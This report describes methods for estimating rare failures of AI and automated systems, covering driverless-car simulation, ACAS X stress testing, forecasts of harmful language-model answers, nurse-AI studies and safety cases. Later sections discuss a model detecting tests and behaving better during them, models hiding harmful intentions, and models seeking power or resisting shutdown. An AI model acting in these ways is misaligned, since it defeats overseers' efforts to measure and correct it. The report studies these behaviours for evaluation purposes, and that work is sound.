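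A random audit of denials would answer part of that question, but it would miss patients whose doctors stopped requesting injections, because without a request there is no denial to audit. To find out what happened to them, CMS would have to follow people with the same back pain in all the states, whether or not anyone requested an injection, and compare how many ended up on stronger painkillers or in an emergency department.

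## Tests that look for failures before anyone is harmed

A study that followed patients with back pain could show that Medicare's pilot had harmed them, but only after the harm was done. Developers can look for failures earlier by testing a system in simulation or on questions they have written themselves. But random tests have the same weakness as road tests. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) explains that the number of simulations needed grows without limit as crashes become rarer. Several methods reduce that number by concentrating on situations where the system is likely to fail.

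### Making danger common in simulation

Suppose a company wants to know how often its driverless car would crash when another vehicle changes lanes in front of it. In 1 of every 1,000 lane changes, the other driver cuts in dangerously close. The car crashes in 2% of these dangerous lane changes and in none of the safe ones, so its crash rate is 1 in 50,000 lane changes. If the company simulates 10,000 lane changes at random, about ten will be dangerous, and it has an 82% chance of seeing no crashes.

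With importance sampling, the company simulates dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

weight = real frequency / frequency in the test

Suppose the company makes half of the 10,000 lane changes dangerous. The car crashes in about 100 of those 5,000. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 1/500, because dangerous lane changes are 500 times as common in the test as on the road. The estimated crash rate is

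100 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 1 in 50,000

with a margin of error of about 20% either way. Random simulation would need about five million runs to be that precise. The weights are essential, because without them the company would conclude that its car crashes in 1% of lane changes. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that tests that favour certain scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions.

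The weights do not correct for a danger the company overlooked. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 50,000 ordinary lane changes for a reason nobody expected, which doubles the true crash rate. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary lane changes, so there is a 90% chance that this fault will not appear and the estimate will stay the same.

Companies do not know in advance exactly which situations are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes software that finds them. It simulated a car driving among five others on about two kilometres of Californian highway, using recordings of real traffic to model the other drivers. After each batch of simulations, the software picked out the most dangerous and made similar conditions more common in the next batch. It learned to box the car in and to make the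 vehicles behind it drive 20% faster.

This method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation. The gain is much smaller than in the lane-change example, where the company already knew what to look for. For one very rare kind of close call, 100,000 runs of the method gave an estimate of 20 per million, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 9. The same number of random runs had a standard error of 14. A much larger random simulation estimated the rate at about 12 per million, which is compatible with both estimates.

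But for a milder and more common kind of close call, importance sampling gave 1,080 per million and the large random simulation gave 1,330. Chance would not usually produce a gap that big. O'Kelly and colleagues had tuned the software to find the most extreme events, so it may have missed some of the milder ones.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails, while adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way it could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the second method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects when aircraft are on course to collide and tells the pilots to climb or descend.

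In the simulator, search software controls how the pilots fly when ACAS X is not giving them instructions. It scores each sequence of manoeuvres by how close the aircraft come to each other and how probable the manoeuvres are under a statistical model of real flights. It uses the scores to decide which manoeuvres to try next. The score has to include probability because almost any system will fail if others behave strangely enough. For example, a car cannot avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment.

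Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18, where the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The system's developers already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real design faults.

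The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the software then looked for manoeuvres that would cause one, so the 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that a system is safe, since the software may have missed a failure.

The method can also compare two versions of a system, such as an update and the version it replaces. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near collisions that would happen with ACAS X but not with the older system it was due to replace, and found 28. A search for near collisions that would happen only with the older system found 39. ACAS X was safer overall, but it was sometimes worse when aircraft were climbing or descending very fast, because it waits longer before alerting pilots to avoid unnecessary alerts.

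In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) searched for ways to make a simulated car crash as it approached a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The car's simple driving program ignored anyone not yet in the road, which let the search cause collisions. But in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that such searches tend to produce crashes the car could not have avoided and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. When they built more knowledge of driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures.

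### Rare answers from language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it chose words partly at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

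Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful one by how probable it was under the original model relative to the altered one. These weights are more reliable than those for road traffic because a language model calculates the probability of every word it might produce, while nobody knows the exact probability of a dangerous lane change. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than random sampling. With 500 answers, it could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

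It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Angell and colleagues also used an AI judge to identify harmful answers, so their estimates leave out any kind of harm the judge failed to detect.

They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. With the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer, the chance was 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

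### Forecasting from a smaller test

Users may ask a model billions of questions, far more than the thousands developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the smaller set to predict rare behaviors in the larger one. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team tested the company's Claude models.

Jones and colleagues started with each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour, such as explaining how to make a poison gas. The highest probability in a set of questions tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set includes more unusual questions. To forecast this rise, they converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest-scoring questions, the logarithm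 of the share of questions above a given score falls linearly as the score increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extended it to higher scores.

If p(n) is the highest probability to expect among n questions, the straight line means that

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the constants C and k come from the fitted line. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore multiplies −ln p(n) by the same fraction.

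Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the formula predicts that it will fall by a third again each time the number of questions increases tenfold.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
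| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Small errors in the test grow as the forecast extends further. If the developer had measured 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 questions, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 questions and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that extrapolates from all the questions in the sample instead of the ten riskiest. The table converts their average errors into multiples, so "20-fold" means a typical forecast was 20 times too high or too low.

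| Forecast | Typical error, ten riskiest questions | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any question | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 questions) | 20-fold | 320-fold |

These errors are large, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and some very poor forecasts raise the average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Their forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer could use such forecasts to spot a risk that will grow a thousandfold after release, but they are too imprecise to show that a risk will stay below a strict limit.

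Most of the forecasts were about the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method's predictions of when the riskiest question would produce such an answer more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether some of the instructions that businesses give a model could lead it to seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer under any instruction were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points against 18, when no instruction in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

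### Estimating failures that nobody can find

If a failure is rare enough, a search may never find an example of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the model's structure. The proposal assumes that developers have a second neural network that flags catastrophic outputs, and it treats the model and this detector as one large network.

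A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The method starts with a statistical description of the possible inputs, such as the average of each number and how the numbers vary together. From this, it calculates the same kind of description for each layer's output in turn. The description of the final output gives the probability that the detector will flag a catastrophe.

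In the Center's example, the detector flags an output only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, each of which depends on a feature that is active for 1 in 100 inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

The estimate depends heavily on the features activating independently. If 1 in a million requests is of an unusual type that activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 1 in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

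The method is not ready for use. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method has not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments, and that nobody knows how to build a suitable detector.

### Testing people and AI together

Many safeguards rely on people, such as the clinicians who review denials in Medicare's pilot, to catch the software's mistakes. Tests of the software alone cannot show how often people will notice them.

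Joint Activity Testing measures how people perform with an AI tool when the tool does well, moderately and badly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the researchers who developed the method, describes a study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers compared four set-ups:

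- no AI
- a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- notes from the AI that highlighted relevant vital signs
- both the prediction and the notes

Participants did well if they gave high ratings to emergencies and low ratings to other patients. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones.

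A fall can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, participants rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. After a 100% fall, they would rate both groups the same on average, and after a 120% fall, they would rate emergencies 0.6 points lower.

The participants did not reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were wrong, even though on their own they easily handled some of the cases that were difficult for it. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. This fits the earlier study in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased AI advice.

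Nearly all participants were students, and the dozen licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience helps. Participants also rated old records, whereas a nurse at a patient's bedside might notice other signs of danger. Even so, the results are a strong reason to test safeguards with the people who will operate them.

Suppose software wrongly labels 50 of 1,000 emergencies as low-risk. Nurses working alone would recognise 90% of those 50 patients, so the hospital assumes that they will catch 45 of the software's errors and miss five. But if the reassuring label leads them to recognise only 40%, they will miss 30. The software might still improve nurses' average performance by helping them recognise more of the other 950 emergencies, so the hospital has to measure separately how nurses perform when the software is wrong.

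### How tests can differ from real use

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can represent and its scoring system counts. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after a software update. Comparing the old and new versions in simulation might have revealed the problem in advance, but only if the simulator included school buses with flashing lights and the search counted passing one as a failure, rather than counting only collisions.

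Importance sampling also needs accurate figures for how often situations occur in the real world. In the lane-change example, if drivers cut in dangerously once in 200 lane changes instead of once in 1,000, the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, five times the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues based their traffic model on data from human drivers, and acknowledge that such data do not show how people behave around driverless cars. If the frequencies were wrong, their method could still find dangerous situations, but its estimates of how common they are would be wrong too.

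Forecasts for language models depend on the riskiest questions following a regular pattern. Suppose 1 question in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model give a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly include none of these, so its ten highest scores would not show that they exist. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for question sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample. They also assumed that later questions would resemble earlier ones, but attackers change their questions when a model refuses to answer.

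A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and act more safely than it would in real use. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but detects 99% of tests and does nothing harmful in those. It would fail 1 test in 100,000 on average, so a developer who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

The Alignment Research Center argues that even a model that deliberately hid harmful intentions would sometimes mistake a test for real use. Its probability of causing a catastrophe in tests would then be higher than a harmless model's, and a good enough estimate of that probability could reveal the difference even if the model had never misbehaved in a test. The argument is theoretical and depends on estimation methods that do not yet exist.

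### Checking tests against real outcomes

Outcome data can show whether a test predicted real failures. If the company in the lane-change example forecasts one crash per 50,000 lane changes, it should expect ten crashes in the first 500,000 on real roads. If there are 25, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the company needs to find out what its simulation got wrong.

The company can check part of the forecast much sooner. It assumed that 1 in 1,000 lane changes would be dangerously close, so it should expect two in the first 2,000. If its cars record ten, it has good evidence that its crash forecast is too low, probably by a factor of about five. Even at the higher rate, there is an 82% chance that none of those 2,000 lane changes caused a crash.

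Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer of a language model could keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of real questions after release and update its forecast as the highest ones rise. The forecast would also depend less on how well the original test questions resembled real ones. If a model failed much more often in real use than in similar tests, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model could tell tests from real use. Hospitals could likewise compare how often nurses corrected the software's errors in a Joint Activity Test with how often they do so on the ward.

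Outcomes cannot directly confirm forecasts of very low failure rates. By the rule of three, a claim that a system fails less than once in 100 million uses would need 300 million uses without a failure to support it. A developer can instead show that the same test correctly predicted more common failures. An assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference and bases her starting confidence on simulations should ask for a record of such predictions, although the rarest failures may have different causes from the common ones.

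## Case reviews, explanations and safety cases

Nobody can confirm from outcomes alone that a system fails less than once in 100 million uses. An assessor who needs that assurance has to know something about how the system works. Many AI models are black boxes, either because their calculations are too complicated to follow or because their owners keep them secret. Researchers disagree about how much this lack of transparency matters when the measured results are good.

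### Does anyone need to understand the model?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never demanded this kind of understanding. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his view as being that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, and that the most important thing about an AI system is that its decisions have proved accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues took a related position in 2021, distrusting current methods of explaining AI decisions and preferring rigorous validation.

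Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already argued against using black boxes for such decisions at all. She distrusts explanations of them too, but she recommends building interpretable models, which people can read directly. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that needs more than 130 pieces of information and that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a short list of rules was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

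Anyone who reads the list can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know this. The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more from interpretable models because they revealed mistakes in the data. She had never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. That claim is harder to extend to software that reads free text. For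 example, no short list of rules could replace the language model that comments on clinical officers' notes in Kenya.

She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This second rule is easier to defend because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for each product.

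Rare failures are a problem for both sides. A drug's rare effects take longer to show up in its results than its common ones. Aspirin stayed the same while doctors gained experience with it, but a developer may replace a sepsis model every three months. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that in high-stakes decisions even one false negative or false positive could be too many. That is too strict as a general standard, because doctors make such errors too, but it fits a failure that could silence an alert in hundreds of hospitals.

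An interpretable model lets people find some faults before anyone is hurt. Researchers trained a neural network to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This was correct for past patients, because hospitals had usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the strange rule at once, while outcome data would have revealed it only after some of them had gone home. A defender of outcome testing can rightly reply that a hospital should never use a model for a decision on which nobody has tested it, but this requires someone to notice that the model is being used for a new decision.

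Reading the model does not reveal faults outside it. If the imaginary hospital's sepsis alert receives another patient's blood results, even a perfectly transparent model will calculate the other patient's risk instead.

### Explanations that are plausible and wrong

Most explanations of black-box models are post hoc, which means that a second program produces them by approximating the model. Rudin points out that such an explanation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one decision in ten. Even with 99.9% agreement, it could miss a fault that affects 1 patient in 10,000, because it could be wrong for every one of those patients.

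An explanation can also reproduce the model's answers for the wrong reasons. In the data Rudin has studied, criminal history is correlated with race, so an explanation based on a defendant's race might match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Saliency maps, a common type of explanation for images, highlight the areas that most influenced the result. Rudin shows a picture of a husky whose saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

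Researchers can test an explanation method by applying it to a model they already understand. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* did this with SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The model was a regression, so its coefficients gave the true contributions, and SHAP's estimates did not come close to them. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that different explanation methods can also contradict each other about the same prediction.

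Explanations may still help developers. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that learned to rely on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this.

It is less clear that explanations help clinicians catch errors in individual cases. In the study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, explanations did not significantly protect the 457 clinicians who received biased advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that adding an explanation did not make participants significantly more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. It also cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental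 evidence that explanations can even make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

The best recent evidence on the other side is an experiment cited in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Radiologists using AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what a safeguard should achieve. However, according to *MDEF-AI*, systematic reviews have found no consistent improvement in decisions.

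The type of explanation may account for some of the difference. A saliency map points a radiologist to a spot she can examine herself. A list of factors behind a recommended dose gives a doctor much less to check, and some participants in the prescribing study thought the listed factors made no physiological sense. So the most useful thing for a sepsis alert to display might be the blood results it used, because a nurse could notice if they belonged to another patient.

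Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold AI to an unfair standard, since human experts' explanations often fail to describe how they really reached a judgement. The comparison is fair for a single decision, but software that gives misleading explanations can give them in every hospital that uses it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users record their own judgement before they see the AI's, a safeguard that does not depend on the explanation being true.

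People subject to a decision may also need an explanation in order to contest it. An Australian who learned that the government had divided her annual income by 26 could see why her Robodebt bill was wrong, without any statistics about other people's bills. The tribunal also saw the error, but the department carried on, so an explanation is of limited use unless someone has to act on it.

### Reviewing a single case

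Hospitals learn from individual failures through morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff reconstruct a death or complication and look for changes that would prevent another, without trying to assign blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a version of these conferences for AI errors and near misses.

The review starts by preserving evidence, since an update may make the error impossible to reproduce. The clinician records what the AI received, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been, what staff did next, and how someone noticed the problem. Investigators then look for the software version, settings, data source and logs, and ask whether routine monitoring should have caught the failure. If the logs are missing, the review continues, but their absence may be another problem to fix.

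A standing group of clinical, information technology and patient safety staff would carry out the review, joined by a pharmacist or other specialist where needed. Mui and colleagues want the group to be independent of the people who develop the AI and manage relations with its vendor. It would report to the hospital's safety or quality committee and have the power to assign changes and follow them up.

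In one of their examples, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. The drug is normally a weekly treatment for this disease, and taking it daily can be fatal. Her old records omit the frequency, and her pill bottle says "daily". The AI recommends renewing the daily dose. The reviewers classify the case in four steps:

- **Trigger:** the records were incomplete and the label on the bottle was wrong.
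- **Mechanism:** the AI accepted the label and did not recognise a well-known danger.
- **Effect on care:** it recommended a dose that could have poisoned the patient.
- **Corrective action:** the hospital adds an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk renewals.

The last step needs a named person and a deadline. The automatic check would protect later patients even if nobody found out why the model made the mistake.

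There is little evidence so far that these reviews work. Mui and colleagues tried their classification on five invented cases, using answers from two commercial language models. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Even if the 20 classifications were independent, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%. Agreement on a classification does not show that the corrective action would make patients safer. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework in practice.

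A case review can help find the cause of failures, which a failure rate alone does not show. Suppose the sepsis alert used to miss 80 of the hospital's 200 sepsis patients a year and now misses 100. A control chart can show that the increase is probably real, but not whether the cause is a new drug that masks fever or a faulty connection to the laboratory. If the faulty connection caused all 20 extra misses, a reviewer who examined ten of the 100 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. She could then trace the fault, though ten cases would give her only a rough idea of how many misses it had caused.

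Reviews also share some weaknesses with incident reports. Mui and colleagues note that a near miss is more likely to reach the group if a clinician recognises that AI was involved. Reviewers who know that a patient died may judge the care too harshly, as the Dutch physicians did when they read cases with bad outcomes. The group could reduce that bias by judging the decision before learning what happened to the patient.

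### A safety case for a triage tool

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover autonomous systems that use machine learning, but the same structure suits a hospital.

In this invented example, a hospital wants to use an AI tool to help sort patients as they arrive at its emergency department. The tool labels each patient "urgent" or "can wait", and a nurse makes the final decision. The main claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for adults who walk into this department. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the hospital divides it into sub-claims.

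| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI labels fewer than 5% of emergencies "can wait" | It mislabelled 30 of 1,000 past emergencies | Staff completed those records after a doctor had examined the patient |
| Nurses correct most of these errors | In a test, nurses overruled 45 of 60 wrong labels | They knew it was a test and were not busy |
| A separate rule sends anyone with very low oxygen straight to a doctor | Engineers checked the rule at every possible reading | Nobody may have measured the patient's oxygen |
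| The hospital will notice if the AI gets worse | Clinicians check a random sample each month | The sample is too small to reveal a rare fault |

Engineers call such doubts defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim is justified. Testing on completed records raises such a doubt, because the AI will have less information about a patient who has just walked in. The hospital could answer it by repeating the test with the notes nurses wrote when patients arrived.

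A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. Mui and colleagues mention triage errors in which a bystander's reassurance leads the AI to underestimate the danger. The hospital could add a reassuring remark, such as "he's often like this", to each of the 1,000 records and rerun the test. If the AI then mislabelled 80 emergencies, the sub-claim would be false for patients who arrive with a reassuring companion. The hospital would have to change the tool or narrow the claim.

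With these numbers, the hospital also has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. If the AI mislabels 3% of emergencies and nurses miss a quarter of those errors, about 0.75% of emergencies will wait when they should not, or about 38 people a year in a department with 5,000 emergencies. The hospital has to compare this with the number who would wait without the AI, which none of the four sub-claims covers.

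Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument incomplete if its main claim could be false even when all its sub-claims are true. The triage case is incomplete by this definition even if the hospital answers every doubt in the table. For example, it doesn't cover a night when the computer system is down, and the nurses may be out of practice at sorting patients unaided.

### Design evidence and operating experience

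Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers of critical systems, such as aircraft controls, develop this kind of argument. The engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it. They list the hazards, write safety requirements to deal with each one, and check that the requirements are sufficient. They specify how the system will work only after these steps, then build it and verify that it meets the requirements. They bring all this together in the safety case.

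Decades of flying have shown which of these steps tend to fail. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that its software met its requirements. The failures came from requirements that did not cover a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Operating experience therefore supports engineers' verification methods and is a reason to put more effort into looking for hazards, though a crash rate alone would support neither conclusion.

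Design evidence is most valuable for failures that are too rare to count. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Knowing that the core does not contain enough fissile material is much more reassuring than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. The hospital could use a similar argument if the triage tool could move patients up the queue but never down. The tool could then never directly send a patient to the back, however strange the input. It could still delay her by moving others ahead, or by making a nurse feel less need to check.

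AI makes both kinds of evidence harder to get. Engineers can normally verify software because they understand how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for a model that learned its behaviour from data. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where people will use it, and so cannot list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby think tests of the model alone justify very little confidence. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers can verify, such as the triage tool's oxygen rule. An assessor could then use conservative Bayesian inference to combine her confidence in those components with the system's failure-free record.

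### Confirmation bias

A safety case starts from the conclusion its author wants to reach. A company that hopes to sell a triage tool will find it easier to collect evidence for the tool than to look for evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. They find that people often apply the method to AI with too little scepticism.

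One of their remedies is to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to the assessor's previous belief, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose ten hospitals try the triage tool on a total of 25,000 patients and see no catastrophic error. A tool that makes such an error once in a million patients would have a 97.5% chance of this clean record, and a tool ten times as dangerous would still have a 78% chance. The clean record is only 1.25 times as likely with the safer tool, so an assessor who initially thought the two tools equally likely should now be 56% confident that the hospitals have the safer one. Reporting only "no catastrophic errors in 25,000 patients" would make the evidence sound much stronger.

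Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend recording every defeater with the answer to it, and writing counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. This works best if the critics are independent, because a company's own staff may list doubts they already know how to answer, which would make the case look rigorous without exposing its weak points. Even an honest critic can raise only the doubts she thinks of. A hospital can add others from its case reviews, as it did with the patient's reassuring companion, but only if someone noticed the error.
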